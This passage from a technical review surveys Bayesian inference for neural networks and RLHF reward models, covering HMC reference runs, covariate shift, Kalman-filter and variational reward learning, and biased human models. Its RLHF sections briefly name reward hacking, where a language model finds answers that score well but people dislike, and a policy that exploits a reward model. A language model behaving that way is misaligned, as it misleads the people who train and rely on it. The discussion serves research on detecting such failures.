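A network with two weights shows how chains can disagree about the weights but agree on the predictions. Suppose its output is w₁ · w₂ · x and the slope that best fits the data is 2. One chain may stay near w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, and another near w₁ = −2 and w₂ = −1. If w₁ has a standard deviation of 0.1 within each chain, its R-hat is about 28. The product w₁w₂ is near 2 in both chains, so the predictions agree. Real networks have many more symmetries of this kind. For example, exchanging two units in a layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change the output. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026)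 reports the same pattern on a regression problem, where adjustments that improved the diagnostics for the weights made no appreciable difference to predictions.

Chains whose predictions agree may still not have converged. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, call weight diagnostics uninformative for Bayesian neural networks and warn that prediction diagnostics can be misleading. The older R-hat can also fail to detect a difference between the first and second halves of a chain. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) gives an example where it equals 1 but rises to 1.56 once each chain is split in half. Izmailov and colleagues checked for drift separately by plotting accuracy and log-likelihood against the number of samples discarded. On CIFAR-10, both improved slowly and levelled off at about 50 discarded samples.

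The most useful check compares one chain's predictions with those of the other two combined. The two sets of predictions had the same most probable class for 94.0% of the test images, and the total variation distance between them averaged 0.074. Sampling noise alone would probably produce a smaller distance. If the sampled networks were split evenly between two classes for an image, predictions from 240 and 480 independent samples would differ by about 0.03 on average, and most test images are probably less ambiguous than that. Either the samples are correlated or the chains explored somewhat different regions. Either way, differences of a few hundredths between fast methods are hard to interpret.

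### Cheaper methods against the HMC predictions

Izmailov and colleagues then compared several cheaper methods with the HMC predictions:

- **Deep ensemble:** 50 separately trained networks.
- **Mean-field variational inference:** an independent normal distribution for each weight.
- **SGLD:** a sampler that uses small batches, adds random noise and skips the acceptance test.
- **Cyclical SGHMC:** SGLD with momentum and a step size that repeatedly jumps up and shrinks again.

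Agreement is the percentage of test images on which a method and HMC choose the same class. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two. The last three columns are for CIFAR-10-C, a copy of the test set with 16 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, at five strengths.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation | Accuracy, damaged | Agreement, damaged | Total variation, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
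| HMC | 89.6 | 94.0 | 0.074 | 70.9 | 86.0 | 0.133 |
| Single network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 0.190 | 71.0 | 72.0 | 0.334 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5 | 91.5 | 0.115 | 77.0 | 79.3 | 0.220 |
| Mean-field | 86.5 | 88.8 | 0.136 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 0.245 |
| SGLD | 89.3 | 91.5 | 0.110 | 78.8 | 78.0 | 0.214 |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 89.6 | 92.7 | 0.099 | 76.4 | 80.9 | 0.194 |

Cyclical SGHMC is as accurate as HMC on undamaged images, but the two choose different classes for 7% of them, which accuracy alone would not have revealed. The deep ensemble, though not a Bayesian method, is closer to the reference than mean-field variational inference, probably because it covers 50 separate solutions while the mean-field method covers the neighbourhood of one. Izmailov and colleagues write that the ensemble also beats SGLD on total variation for undamaged images, but their figures show SGLD slightly ahead (0.110 against 0.115).

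Part of the ensemble's distance from the reference may come from a different prior rather than from inference error. The penalty on large weights in its networks appears to correspond to a prior variance of 1/10, while the reference used 1/5, so their target posteriors were slightly different. The team tuned every method for accuracy on held-out images, which is reasonable for a user but complicates a comparison of posteriors.

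The reference was also less well calibrated than the deep ensemble and the mean-field method. Its confidence tended to be lower than its accuracy. A method can score better against the truth by departing from the exact posterior, as with variance inflation in the weather filters.

### A competition scored against the reference

The HMC runs were the reference for a public competition at NeurIPS 2021, a machine-learning conference. According to *neurips bdl competition* (2021), the organisers wanted to measure how well fast methods reproduce the Bayesian prediction, which test accuracy does not measure. They ran a light track on CIFAR-10 and an extended track that added medical images and regression problems. All entrants had to use the same network for a given dataset, since a different network would have a different posterior. They could use data augmentation, but *Approximate Inference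 in Bayesian Deep Learning*, the competition's list of questions and answers, notes that the HMC sampler did not use it.

The competition scored classification by agreement and total variation, and regression by a Wasserstein distance. *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022) reports that there were hundreds of submissions and that all the winning entries used approximations with several peaks. Team ApproxBayes (2021), a group at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, won both tracks.

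*Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) gives competition scores for three approaches. Multi-IVON combines several normal distributions, each fitted by a variational method. Multi-SWAG also combines normal distributions, but sets their widths by how much the weights move late in training. The third, an anchored ensemble, pulls each network towards its own random draw from the prior instead of towards zero. This is similar to the RML method from reservoir modelling, and it keeps the networks different from each other where the data don't constrain them.

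The organisers later released the HMC samples and the scoring program. Anyone can now compare a new method with the samples, but can also tune the method until it matches them. A fair test would need a second reference, on a different dataset or network, that the method's developers had not seen.

### Why the reference fails on damaged images

On damaged images, HMC was no more accurate than a single ordinary network and eight percentage points less accurate than SGLD. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) investigated why in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. Covariate shift means that the inputs change after training while the correct answer for each input stays the same. Their most striking example was heavily pixelated photographs, on which HMC was right 44% of the time and a single network with the most probable weights was right 69% of the time.

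They explain this using images of handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are black, with value zero, in every training example. A weight attached to such a pixel is always multiplied by zero, so it has no effect on the likelihood and its posterior is exactly its prior. HMC correctly gives it a random value from the prior in every sampled network. Ordinary training penalises large weights, and since this weight doesn't affect the fit to the data, the penalty drives it to zero. If noise later lights up the corners, they have no effect on the ordinary network's output, but each sampled network multiplies them by random numbers.

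Averaging over many networks doesn't remove the effect. Suppose 100 corner pixels take the value 0.5 and their weights have a variance of 1/5. Their combined contribution to a unit in the next layer then has mean 0 and standard deviation 2.24. These contributions would average out in a linear model, and the same is true for the last layer of a reward model if that layer is linear. But a common type of unit outputs max(0, z), where z is its total input. If z was zero before the damage, the unit's average output rises from 0 to 0.89, and the later layers receive a signal that was absent in training.

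The same holds for any linear combination of inputs that is constant across the training data. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness, the data determine only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution. Noise typically breaks such patterns, while rotating or shifting an image tends to preserve them. This fits the kinds of damage that hurt HMC most.

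This also helps to explain why faster methods avoid the problem. Each member of a deep ensemble is an ordinary network, with these weights near zero. The mean-field method avoids it partly because it underestimates the posterior variance in some directions. In the two-pixel example, suppose each weight has a prior variance of 1 and the data measure their sum with an error variance of 0.01. The exact posterior variance of the difference between the weights is 2. The best approximation that treats the weights as independent gives 0.02, a hundred times too small, so noise in that direction has much less effect. For a single dead pixel, a fully optimised mean-field method would return the prior, as HMC does.

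A fast method that matched the reference would therefore fail in the same way. An anchored ensemble would do so by design, because a weight that the data don't affect stays at its random anchor. The figures for damaged images partly fit this, since cyclical SGHMC is both closer to HMC and less accurate than SGLD. Izmailov and colleagues suggest in the first paper that good results on damaged data "may be a sign of *poor* posterior approximation".

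The fault lies in the prior, which treats a pixel that never varied as being as important as any other. The follow-up paper tries a prior that gives first-layer weights little variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary:

w ~ N(0, aΣ + εI)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, a sets the overall scale and ε is a small constant. HMC with this prior was competitive with deep ensembles on many kinds of image damage, though it still did worse than a single network on images with altered contrast.

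For reward models, a weight of zero is not always a safe guess. It was a good guess for the corner pixels only because noise in a corner is unrelated to which digit the image shows. Suppose that a reward network has an input for flooding, and all of the commuter's demonstrations come from dry days. With the usual penalty, every member of an ordinary ensemble gives flooding a weight near zero, so they all predict that it makes no difference. Networks sampled from the exact posterior differ in their predictions about flooding, so a system that asks for guidance when predictions differ would do so before choosing a flooded street.

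The 2021 runs give some support to this defence of the exact posterior. When the CIFAR-10 network was tested on images from two other datasets, HMC gave a random unfamiliar image lower confidence than a random CIFAR-10 image 86% and 88% of the time, compared with 85% on both for a deep ensemble. A comparison for reward models should therefore include features that are missing from the training data and score the reference's predictions there. If the reference does badly, the researcher should change the prior before trying to approximate the resulting posterior more closely.

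### Doubts about the target posterior

Some researchers think that the standard posterior is the wrong target even for undamaged images. Earlier experiments found that networks predicted better with a "cold" posterior, which is the posterior density raised to a power greater than 1, making it narrower. Izmailov and colleagues attributed most of this improvement to data augmentation. Without augmentation, their film-review network did best with the standard posterior.

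In *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024) returned to ResNet-20 and CIFAR-10 with a sampler that needs less computation. They argue that the usual model assumes a higher rate of labelling errors than this carefully checked dataset contains, especially with augmentation, and therefore fits the training data too loosely. Widening the normal prior on the weights barely changed the posterior's confidence. A prior that directly favours confident predictions nearly matched the accuracy of a cold posterior. Any such change to the prior defines a new posterior, so the old reference, which took 61 million passes, is no longer a valid check.

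### Samplers since 2025

Sampling takes much less compute now than it did at the time of the HMC runs. Sommer and Rügamer argue that sampling takes about as long as training if the chain starts from a well-trained network, whereas older methods took 10 or 100 times as long. In the results they list for networks with 11 million to 73 million weights, samplers matched or beat ensembles and other ordinary training methods. Researchers have also sampled 218 million of a language model's 8 billion weights. This raised a score for detecting unfamiliar text from 0.80 to 0.95, but slightly worsened the model's predictions of English text.

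These samplers are rarely suitable as references. Many skip HMC's acceptance test, which would reject most moves in such large networks, and their chains stay close to where they start. Sommer and Rügamer argue that the error from skipping the test is usually smaller than the errors from poor starting points and too few samples. This is a good reason to use the samplers in practice, but a reference needs all three errors to be small. Sommer and Rügamer also acknowledge that nobody can guarantee convergence for networks of this size.

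*Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics* (Paulin, Whalley and colleagues, 2024) presents a sampler that reduces the bias from small batches. It goes through the batches in one order and then in reverse, so that much of the error cancels. The remaining bias shrinks with the square of the step size, so one simple check is to halve the step size and see whether the predictions change. The proof assumes a posterior with a single peak, but those of real networks have many. Paulin and colleagues sample around chosen peaks and judge the results by accuracy and calibration on test images, without an HMC reference for the posterior.

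Other recent work has the same gap. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) calls HMC the "golden standard" but highly impractical. *Conditional Diffusion Sampling* (2026) measures distances from true samples on its other problems, but has no true samples for its neural network. There, it scores how well each sampled network predicts test data and averages the scores. Like squared error, this average favours a method whose samples have no spread.

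Researchers can check their sampling more thoroughly on small networks. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) combined ten HMC runs from different starting points and found no considerable improvement in error or coverage over one run. This fits the 2021 finding that two or three runs were only slightly better than one for the same total amount of computing. *Quenched Ensemble Sampling* (2026) first checks its sampler against an exact formula on a simpler problem, then compares it with other samplers on networks with two layers of 16 units.

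A reward network of that size would be a practical place to start. Researchers could run several HMC chains to infer its weights from gridworld demonstrations, then compare fast methods with those chains on predicted choices and on the returns of fixed plans. Symmetries between the weights don't affect either quantity. Sommer and Rügamer call for shared collections of posterior samples as benchmarks, and samples from such a network would be a useful addition.

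## Reward models trained on human comparisons: which parts can be checked exactly

Developers of language models usually learn rewards from human comparisons rather than demonstrations. They show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a network, the reward model, to predict people's choices. The language model then learns by trial and error to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It can fail through reward hacking, where the language model finds answers that score well but that people would not like, so it would help to know where the reward model is uncertain.

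Several recent methods estimate that uncertainty, but the papers that introduce them don't compare their estimates with an accurately sampled posterior. That comparison would be very hard for the whole network, but it is easy for the last layer alone.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual human model for comparisons comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

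P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

This is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with rewards in place of Q-values. The person in the first section who chose A over B five times was following the same rule. If the options are stretches of robot behaviour instead of texts, R for each stretch is the sum of the rewards along it.

Inference takes much less computation without Q-values, because a comparison requires only two sums and no planning. In *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, Brown and Niekum (2019) estimate that drawing one posterior sample from demonstrations of an Atari video game takes more than ten hours, because each candidate reward function needs its own trained player.

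Comparisons don't show how good the answers are overall. A person who picks the better of two terrible answers provides the same data as one who picks the better of two excellent ones. The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change its result.

### Ensembles, Laplace and variational methods

Ensembles are the simplest way to add uncertainty estimates to a reward model, but training several models multiplies the computation. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, instead apply a Laplace approximation to the last layer of one reward model. That layer has only about 512 weights, so they can calculate the curvature exactly. They use the resulting variances to choose which answers to compare next.

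With 1,400 comparisons, the reward model's accuracy on new prompts rose from 56.1% to 59.7%. In a single run with 3,500, it rose from 54.9% to 63.5%. The preference labels came from another reward model instead of a human. The method draws one answer from the posterior and then picks a rival, either the one whose result is most uncertain or a strong one. The gains are weak evidence that the variances are right, since in the smaller experiment picking the most uncertain rival scored 59.6% and picking a strong one scored 59.3%.

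Variational methods can cover more of the model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) write the reward as a sum of non-negative factors, with a prior that pushes most of them towards zero. Trained on 40,000 comparisons, their model predicted 74.2% of held-out preferences, versus 68.8% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and 69.9% for an ensemble. On a test where the worse answer is deliberately longer, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

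The stated uncertainty is harder to interpret, because the training objective multiplies the KL term by a weight η that the researcher chooses. The distribution that maximises such an objective is proportional to

prior × likelihood^(1/η)

This distribution is the posterior when η = 1. Setting η = 0.1 would count each comparison ten times, which would make the distribution far too narrow even if the optimiser worked perfectly.

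Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, use a similar weight, λ. Their reward model takes a few example comparisons along with the prompt and returns a Beta distribution for the probability that the person would prefer answer A. They prove what the best output is for a single training pair, and with a uniform prior and N examples it works out to Beta(1 + N/λ, 1). For 16 examples and λ = 1, this is Beta(17, 1), which has a mean of 0.94 and is exactly the posterior for someone who has chosen A over B 16 times. But the examples come from other prompts, and Hong and colleagues say that they are not repeated observations of the pair. With λ = 0.1, another value they tried, the mean would be 0.994. A network that has to fit conflicting pairs will be less confident, but its confidence still depends on λ, as AVRIL's did.

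*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applies variational inference to a language model's behaviour to estimate what the model was trained to pursue.

### Kalman filters for rewards

The methods above have to go back over old comparisons whenever a new one arrives. A Kalman filter does not, which suits a robot that learns while someone uses it. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, consider a robot arm that carries coffee across a desk. The person pushes it away from a laptop, and the robot has to work out why. Its reward function is a weighted sum of known features of the path, such as how much of it passes over the laptop, and the filter treats the features of the corrected path as a noisy measurement of what the person wants:

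new weights = old weights + K × (features of corrected path − features of robot's path)

An earlier method used the same rule with a fixed learning rate instead of the gain K. The filter adds a covariance matrix to track uncertainty, so if the push also moved the arm away from a nearby table, the robot can be confident that the person wants it to avoid the laptop but unsure about the table.

That reward function had a handful of weights. A neural network has thousands or more, and the covariance matrix grows with the square of their number. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, therefore run an extended Kalman filter, which replaces the model with a straight-line approximation, on only 200 combinations of the weights. They call the method PreferenceEKF:

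1. Train the network on eight labelled comparisons for 420 steps, and save 200 of the weight settings it passes through.
2. Use those settings to find 200 main directions of change. Write the weights as θ = Az + θ*, where θ* is the final setting, the columns of A are the directions, and z holds 200 coordinates.
3. Give each coordinate a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 0.07.
4. Draw 100 values of z, which define 100 networks. From a pool of 150,000 unlabelled comparisons, choose the one on which the networks are individually confident but disagree most.
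5. Get the label, update the mean and covariance of z, and return to step 4, until the person has answered 60 questions.

Zhou and Biyik tested this on 12 simulated robot tasks, with labels generated from the true reward by the Bradley–Terry rule. The network had two layers of 64 units. They compared PreferenceEKF with four other methods: an ensemble of five networks, dropout (which switches off random units to produce varied predictions), a Laplace approximation for the whole network, and MCMC on the last layer. The table's score is the log-likelihood of held-out comparisons, averaged over the course of learning and rescaled. The last column shows how much each method gained when it was used to select questions, compared with selecting them at random.

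| Method | Score behind PreferenceEKF | Gain from choosing questions |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0 | 0.01 |
| Last-layer MCMC | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Ensemble | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Laplace | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Dropout | 0.25 | −0.02 |

PreferenceEKF and last-layer MCMC performed about equally well, but PreferenceEKF took 12 minutes and MCMC took 13 hours. PreferenceEKF saves most of that time by not revisiting old comparisons.

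The last column shows that choosing informative questions, the main purpose of the uncertainty estimate, made no statistically significant difference for PreferenceEKF. When the labels came from a crowd of real people, no method predicted well or gained from choosing its questions. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the crowd's preferences were too varied for a single reward function to capture. When they trained robot policies on the learned rewards, all five methods led to similar returns.

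### What the filter does to a single comparison

An extended Kalman filter assumes that measurement noise is normal, but a comparison has only two possible results. PreferenceEKF codes the result as 0 or 1 and assumes a noise variance of 0.07. Under the Bradley–Terry model the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of a 1, and it reaches 0.25 when the two options are equally likely. In that case the filter treats the label as about 3.6 times as informative as it is. The paper's appendix also describes P(A) and P(B) as two measurements with independent noise. Since the two always sum to one, this would count every label twice.

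The example in the first section shows the effect. In that example, w is the reward of A minus the reward of B, and the person keeps choosing A. The filter in this table uses a noise variance of 0.07, counts each label once, and repeats its straight-line approximation until the answer stops changing.

| Quantity | Exact, one choice | Filter, one choice | Exact, five choices | Filter, five choices |
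|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of w | 1.21 | 1.52 | 2.45 | 2.34 |
| Standard deviation of w | 1.59 | 1.34 | 1.24 | 0.96 |
| Probability that w is negative | 22% | 13% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Probability that w is above 5 | 1.2% | 0.5% | 3.1% | 0.3% |

The filter is overconfident from the first choice, and after five choices it understates the chance of a very strong preference by a factor of ten. A larger noise variance would help. But Zhou and Biyik chose their noise levels by how well the method predicted comparisons, and they report that its performance is sensitive to all of these levels.

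Limiting the filter to 200 directions is another source of false confidence. If the robot's state consists of 17 numbers, the network has about 5,400 weights, so the filter assigns zero uncertainty to more than 5,000 directions.

### What each paper tests against

The table lists the tests that each paper reports in its main results.

| Paper | Held-out comparisons | Calibration | Task performance | Accurately sampled posterior |
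|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Biyik | Log-likelihood | Yes | Returns of robot policies | No |
| Cercola and colleagues | Accuracy | No | Error on optimisation problems | No |
| Duan and colleagues | Accuracy | No | Benchmarks and human ratings after RLHF | No |
| Hong and colleagues | Accuracy | Yes | Mathematics after reinforcement learning | No |
| Bou and colleagues | Accuracy | Yes | Toxicity after RLHF | No |
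| Brown and Niekum | No | No | Game scores, ranking of policies | Sampled, but with little evidence of convergence |

The literature lacks a measured distance between an approximate posterior and an accurate sample from the same posterior, with the same features, prior and comparisons. Zhou and Biyik come closest because they compare their filter with an MCMC method, but they score that method only on its predictions. It also couldn't serve as a reference for their filter. It samples the last layer's weights, while the filter tracks combinations of all the weights under a different prior, so even a perfect filter would give a different answer.

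In the previous section's image-classification runs, a deep ensemble was better calibrated than the HMC reference, so low calibration error doesn't imply a good posterior approximation. Zhou and Biyik, however, take PreferenceEKF's low calibration error as a sign of one.

### Why the last layer is easy to sample

Suppose a researcher trains a reward model and then freezes everything except the last layer. Each answer now has a fixed list of features φ, and its reward is w · φ, the weighted sum of those features. For comparison i, let x_i be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one. With a normal prior of standard deviation s on each weight, the log posterior is

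log p(w | D) = −Σ log(1 + exp(−β w · x_i)) − |w|² / (2s²) + constant

This is logistic regression, one of the most thoroughly studied models in statistics. Let p_i be the probability that w gives to the observed result of comparison i. Along any direction v of length 1, the second derivative of the log posterior is

−β² Σ p_i(1 − p_i)(v · x_i)² − 1/s²

The sum can't be negative, so the first term is never positive, and the second term is always negative. The log posterior therefore curves downwards everywhere and in every direction, which means it is concave and has exactly one peak.

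Because the posterior has a single peak, the chains cannot miss a distant second one, as they could have in the membrane and fluid-flow references. The prior sets a minimum curvature, which keeps the tails thin. The curvature also has a maximum, because p(1 − p) is never above 1/4, and a researcher can use that maximum to calculate a safe step size for HMC before the run starts. All of this depends on fixing s in advance. If s were also unknown, the posterior could have a funnel like that of the eight-schools model.

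HMC can handle a large number of weights without much difficulty. For posteriors like this one, the number of gradients it needs per independent draw grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights, so going from 64 weights to 4,096 should increase that number less than threefold. Features from a language model are often strongly correlated, which makes the posterior long and thin, but changing coordinates based on the curvature at the peak largely corrects this. With 10,000 comparisons and 4,096 features, a gradient takes about 160 million operations, or perhaps ten milliseconds. At 30 gradients per draw, 10,000 draws would take less than an hour.

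### Bayesian reward extrapolation

Brown and Niekum showed in 2019 that sampling the last layer is practical. Their method, Bayesian reward extrapolation, learns to play Atari games from 12 mediocre demonstrations and a ranking of every pair. A network turns each screen into 65 features. The program adds up the features over each demonstration once and stores the totals, so testing a new set of weights takes only one dot product per pair. Running MCMC for 100,000 steps took about five minutes on a laptop. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) developed the method further, with features that the network learns partly from tasks other than ranking.

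The posterior's lower tail helped identify a bad policy in the game Breakout. The policy never released the ball and had a true score of 0, but the learned reward gave a little for every moment of play. Its average return under the posterior was therefore 6,256, compared with 21.5 for a policy whose true score was 43.8. Its 5th percentile was −135, compared with 11.6 for the better policy. Choosing by average return would have selected the policy that never released the ball, while choosing by the 5th percentile would have rejected it. An approximation that estimates the lower tail poorly could miss such a case.

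These runs fall short as a reference, though. The evidence that they converged is a plot of three randomly chosen weights. The method also rescales every proposal so that the absolute values of the weights add up to one, which makes some moves more likely than their reversals, and the published acceptance rule doesn't correct for this. The allowed weights form the surface of a many-sided solid, so the proof of a single peak doesn't apply. A normal prior avoids the last two problems.

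Brown and Niekum also used the same rankings both to train the features and then to infer the weights. On some games the posterior ranked policies poorly, and they suspect the features overfitted the rankings.

### An experiment on frozen features

The dialogue dataset that Cercola and colleagues used has about 112,000 comparisons for training and 12,500 for testing. A researcher could train a small reward model on 100,000 of the training comparisons, freeze it, and infer the last layer's weights from the rest, so that no comparison is used twice. The number of comparisons should increase in stages, for example from 50 to 500 to 5,000, because the largest disagreements in the seismic tests occurred at intermediate amounts of data.

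A prior standard deviation of s = 1 per weight is too wide. With 512 independent features, each scaled to a variance of 1, it gives the reward gap between two random answers a standard deviation of 32, so nearly every comparison would have an almost certain outcome. Setting s to 1/16 reduces the gap's standard deviation to 2, the same as in the one-unknown example.

The reference would be four HMC chains that start from scattered points and meet the *posteriordb* conditions, with 100,000 draws in total if small probabilities matter. Logistic regression also has a specialised sampler, the Pólya–Gamma method, which needs no gradients or step size. Agreement between the two methods would be much better evidence that the reference is correct than agreement between two runs of the same program.

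The fast methods should include a Laplace approximation, variational inference with and without correlations between weights, and an extended Kalman filter that processes each comparison once. All of them must use the same prior and the same β. An ordinary ensemble of last layers would be pointless here because there is only one peak, so every member would end up with identical weights and the ensemble would show no uncertainty. An anchored ensemble with resampled comparisons would restore some spread.

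Distances between individual weights mean little, because the features themselves are arbitrary. The comparison should instead measure:

- the mean and standard deviation of the reward gap for held-out pairs, with errors in units of the reference's standard deviation
- the probability that the person prefers the answer that the system is about to give less credit to, especially where the reference puts it below 1%
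- the 5th percentile of the average reward of a few fixed policies, including one designed to exploit the reward model
- how much information is lost when the fast method chooses the next question, as judged by the reference

A second set of labels, simulated from weights drawn from the prior, would allow simulation-based calibration on the same features.

PreferenceEKF needs a separate reference solution. The network is nonlinear, so the log posterior is no longer concave, but HMC on z is still practical because the subspace has only 200 unknowns and the person answers only 60 questions. Comparing the filter with HMC in the same subspace would isolate the error of the Kalman update. Repeating the HMC run in a larger subspace would show how much uncertainty the original one leaves out.

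### Uncertainty about the features

An exact posterior for the last layer is still computed as if the features were known. If the frozen network gives two answers identical features, their reward gap is zero for every possible w, so the posterior assigns probability 1 to the person being indifferent between them, however many samples are drawn. In the commuter's case, a network trained only on dry days might represent flooded and dry streets identically, and then no distribution over the last layer could represent uncertainty about how much flooding matters to the commuter.

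The method of Cercola and colleagues has the same omission. It retrains about 6 million weights in the last two layers as comparisons arrive, but its variances cover only the final 512 weights.

A researcher can estimate how much uncertainty about the features a last-layer posterior leaves out by training several networks from different starting points, freezing all but the last layer of each, and sampling that layer's weights. If the predicted reward gaps differ between networks by more than the posteriors' standard deviations, uncertainty about the features dominates, and an accurate last-layer posterior would be of limited use. For a very small reward network, the whole-network HMC runs suggested in the previous section could sample the posterior over all the weights.

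### What would verify the Alignment Auditor

Bou and colleagues start with a language model and a version of it that RLHF has made less toxic. For each prompt they take one completion from each model and treat the less toxic model's completion as preferred. They use fixed text features, a normal prior and the Bradley–Terry likelihood, so their posterior is the concave one described above. They approximate it with independent normal distributions for the weights and update those distributions over five rounds of data.

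As in the two-pixel example, treating the weights as independent can greatly understate the uncertainty in them. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.95 across 400 comparisons, each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1, and the predicted probabilities are near 50%. Each weight's exact posterior standard deviation is then about 0.29, but the independent approximation gives 0.10.

Their main evidence that the ambiguity shrinks is that the distribution contracts from round to round, and they say that an expansion would point to conflicting data. But contraction is guaranteed. At the optimum of their objective, each weight's variance satisfies

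1/σ²_new = 1/σ²_old + α² Σ E[p_i(1 − p_i)] x_i²

where α plays the part of β, x_i is the difference in that feature in comparison i, and E is the average over the approximate posterior. Nothing on the right can be negative, so the variance can't grow, whatever the labels are. Coin-flip labels would actually shrink it faster than consistent ones, because they keep the probabilities near 50%, where p(1 − p) is largest. An expansion could only mean that the optimiser had not finished.

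Bou and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of a text's reward and the text's distance from the training data. In a linear model, unusual features produce a large variance almost automatically, and the correlation would be the same if every variance were 100 times too small. In their final test, retraining the original model on the inferred reward reduced toxicity about as much as retraining it on the true reward. This is good evidence for the average reward function, but the test doesn't use the variance.

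HMC on the same features would measure the error of the variational step directly. Checking the likelihood is also possible, thanks to a convenient property of RLHF. Training maximises reward minus κ times the KL divergence from the original model, and if it succeeds fully, the new model's probability for a completion o is proportional to

(original probability of o) × exp(R(o)/κ)

If one completion comes from each model and their order is unknown, the probability that o₁ came from the new model is 1/(1 + exp(−(R(o₁) − R(o₂))/κ)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with α = 1/κ, so in this ideal case the assumed human model is exactly right and the scale of the reward is also known.

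A twin experiment could test the program. The researcher would draw weights from the prior, generate many completions per prompt from the original model, and select among them with probability proportional to exp(R/κ), which imitates perfect training on a known reward. The program would pass if, over many repetitions, the true weights had uniform ranks within the inferred distributions. Replacing the selected completions with those of a model trained in the ordinary way would then show how much imperfect training distorts the inferred distributions.

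The researcher could also check the posterior against the toxicity classifier that served as the true reward. This would involve finding pairs of completions that reward functions drawn from the posterior rank differently, then testing whether the classifier's ranking matches the majority's as often as the posterior predicts. An auditor of a commercial model would have no such classifier, and would also have to decide whether a weighted sum of text features can describe that model's objectives at all.

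## Simulated people with biases: exact inference under a wrong human model

So far, we have assumed in every comparison that the human model is correct. But real people don't always follow the Boltzmann rule, because they procrastinate, act out of habit and misjudge their situation. An exact posterior under the wrong rule can be both narrow and wrong, in which case it hardly matters how closely a fast method matches it. On this view, researchers should correct the human model before they worry about approximation.

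### A person who takes the default

The person who chose A over B five times provides a simple test of this objection. Suppose that A is preselected, and that half the time the person accepts it without thinking. The rest of the time they follow the Boltzmann rule, so

P(A) = 0.5 + 0.5/(1 + exp(−w))

The prior on w is still normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The table gives the probability that w is negative, meaning that the person actually prefers B.

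| | Boltzmann rule (wrong) | Rule with the default (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | 1.1% | 14.2% |
| Laplace approximation | 3.5% | 12.6% |

The difference between rows is the inference error, which is at most 2.4 percentage points. The difference between columns is the model error, which is 13 points under exact inference and 9 under the Laplace approximation.

The two errors also partly cancel. Under the wrong model, the Laplace approximation's 3.5% is closer to the right answer than the exact 1.1%, so replacing the approximation with a perfect sampler would make the result worse. Similarly, with the neural networks, HMC did worse on damaged images than cruder methods.

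Predicting further choices would not expose the wrong model, because both models make almost the same prediction. The wrong model gives the next choice an 87.8% chance of being A, and the right model gives it 87.9%. The five observed choices are only weak evidence about which model is right, since their probability is 19% under the wrong model and 34% under the right one. An observer who initially thought the two models equally likely would, after seeing these choices, assign a 9.5% probability to w being negative.

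More data of the same kind would make the wrong model's answer worse. Someone with w = −1 prefers B, but the default leads them to choose A 63% of the time. After 1,000 typical choices, the posterior under the Boltzmann rule has a mean of about 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.07, so the observer is practically certain that the person prefers A. Under the right model, the posterior is centred near −1 with a standard deviation of 0.15.

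### Donuts, temptation and closed shops

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, studied richer biases on a problem small enough to solve by enumeration. An agent walks through a grid of streets to eat at a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or one of two branches of a donut store. It may have false beliefs, for example about which shops are open. It may also discount hyperbolically, dividing the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd.

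Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent abandon its own plans. Suppose k = 1, a donut is worth 6, and a meal at the café, two steps beyond the donut store, is worth 10. Five steps before the donut store, the donut counts for 6/6 = 1 and the café for 10/8 = 1.25, so the agent heads for the café. At the donut store, the donut counts for 6 and the café for only 3.3. A "naive" agent doesn't foresee this change, so it takes the short route past the donut store and stops for a donut, while a "sophisticated" agent foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the store.

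The observer has to infer the value of each restaurant, the agent's beliefs, its discounting and how noisy its choices are. Evans and colleagues gave all of these uniform priors, divided the continuous variables into grids, and evaluated every combination of values.

In one scenario, the agent sets off along the short route to the café but ends up in a donut store, after passing up another branch of the store closer to its starting point. A simple preference for donuts or for the café doesn't explain this path. The posterior puts most of its probability on very noisy choices or a naive agent. If the agent is naive, it must value the café more than the donut, but not by enough to have resisted the donut.

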